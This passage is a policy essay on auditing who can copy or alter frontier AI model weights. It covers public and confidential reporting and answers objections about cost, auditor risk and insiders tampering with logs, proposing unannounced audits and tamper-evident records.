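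> Between 1 and 26 March 2027, an outside team examined every known system that stores or controls unreleased weights. It did not examine our cloud provider's own administrators. The number of people who could copy the weights without anyone else's approval fell from 57 at the start to 12 by 30 April. The team found 34 undocumented privileged accounts, two of them critical. It also found 17 of 20 test accounts (85%, with a 95% interval of 62% to 97%). One high-grade repair is overdue.

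An AI developer's annual report on privileged access should give the number of people with access to model weights, and the number of software agents or agent launchers with that access. Outsiders can then compare one year with the next and ask about the gaps. A company worried about revealing exact numbers could publish a range, such as "10 to 20 people".

The confidential annex contains the names, systems, routes and evidence. The board's audit committee needs it, and a regulator should be able to read it on the company's premises. The annex should also record every change the company requested to the public summary, so a regulator can see whether the company removed something to protect security or to avoid embarrassment.

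### Objection: the audit costs too much and slows research

An audit by eight people working for ten weeks, at $8,000 per person per week, would cost $640,000, which is very little compared with a frontier developer's revenue. Owners would also have to explain their accounts, which would take 230 hours for 460 accounts at half an hour each.

A careless repair could cost more than the whole audit. If a training run uses 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, disabling the wrong service account for eight hours would waste $1.6 million. Engineers should test each change on a small job first, then make it while the run is paused or just after it saves its progress. The 24-hour deadline for critical accounts still applies, even though it will occasionally interrupt useful work.

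The objection is stronger against permanent restrictions. If 50 researchers a day each wait 20 minutes for a colleague's approval, the company loses nearly 17 hours of work every day. Thiergart and colleagues accept that security standards for frontier AI should take productivity into account. The company can reduce the delay by requiring approval only for actions that could copy or change weights. It can also start by removing access that nobody uses, since this slows no one down.

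### Objection: the auditor becomes a new risk

An auditor who can read every system's settings knows more about the routes to the model weights than almost anyone else, and her record of those routes would be very useful to a spy. An outside audit firm may also have weaker security than the developer.

The company can limit this risk by letting auditors see who has privileged access without giving them that access. Auditors need to see what permissions each account has, but not the model weights or secrets such as keys, which they can match across systems by fingerprint. They can work on company machines that block copying of the access map, using accounts that expire when the audit ends. No auditor needs the complete map until the team combines its results, and someone outside the team should monitor the logs of the team's activity.

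A dishonest auditor could still remember an open route and sell the information. Closing critical routes as the team finds them reduces this risk. In the earlier example, eight auditors received temporary permission to read settings, and 45 people lost the ability to copy the weights on their own. That seems a good exchange, provided the company closes the auditors' accounts afterwards.

### Objection: insiders can alter the records

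An administrator who expects an audit could delete a hidden account the day before and recreate it the day after. They could also leave it off the list they give the auditor, or edit the logs. NIST warns that privileged users who are being audited may interfere with the records.

Starting the audit unannounced makes it harder for an administrator to delete undocumented accounts in time, and NIST allows for unannounced tests. The auditor can also compare current accounts with old backups, and repeat the comparison a few weeks after the audit appears to have finished. Because the administrator may be able to edit the company's logs, it is also useful to check records he can't edit, such as the cloud provider's bills or a supplier's record of its own logins.

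For future audits, NIST recommends sending logs to a separate system or to storage that nobody can overwrite. The people who manage access shouldn't also manage the logs, and deleting a log should require two people. Adding a hash of the previous entry to each new one makes later changes detectable, as long as someone outside the team keeps a copy of the latest hash. None of this helps if the administrator keeps an action from being logged. The auditor's harmless test actions can reveal a log that is switched off, but probably not one that omits only one account.

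Several insiders working together could still defeat the audit, as could one person who controls every source of evidence. The auditor can at least find out whether anyone has that much control. If one administrator can access the model weights and erase the evidence, the auditor should rate this access as a critical finding, even if the administrator has done nothing wrong.
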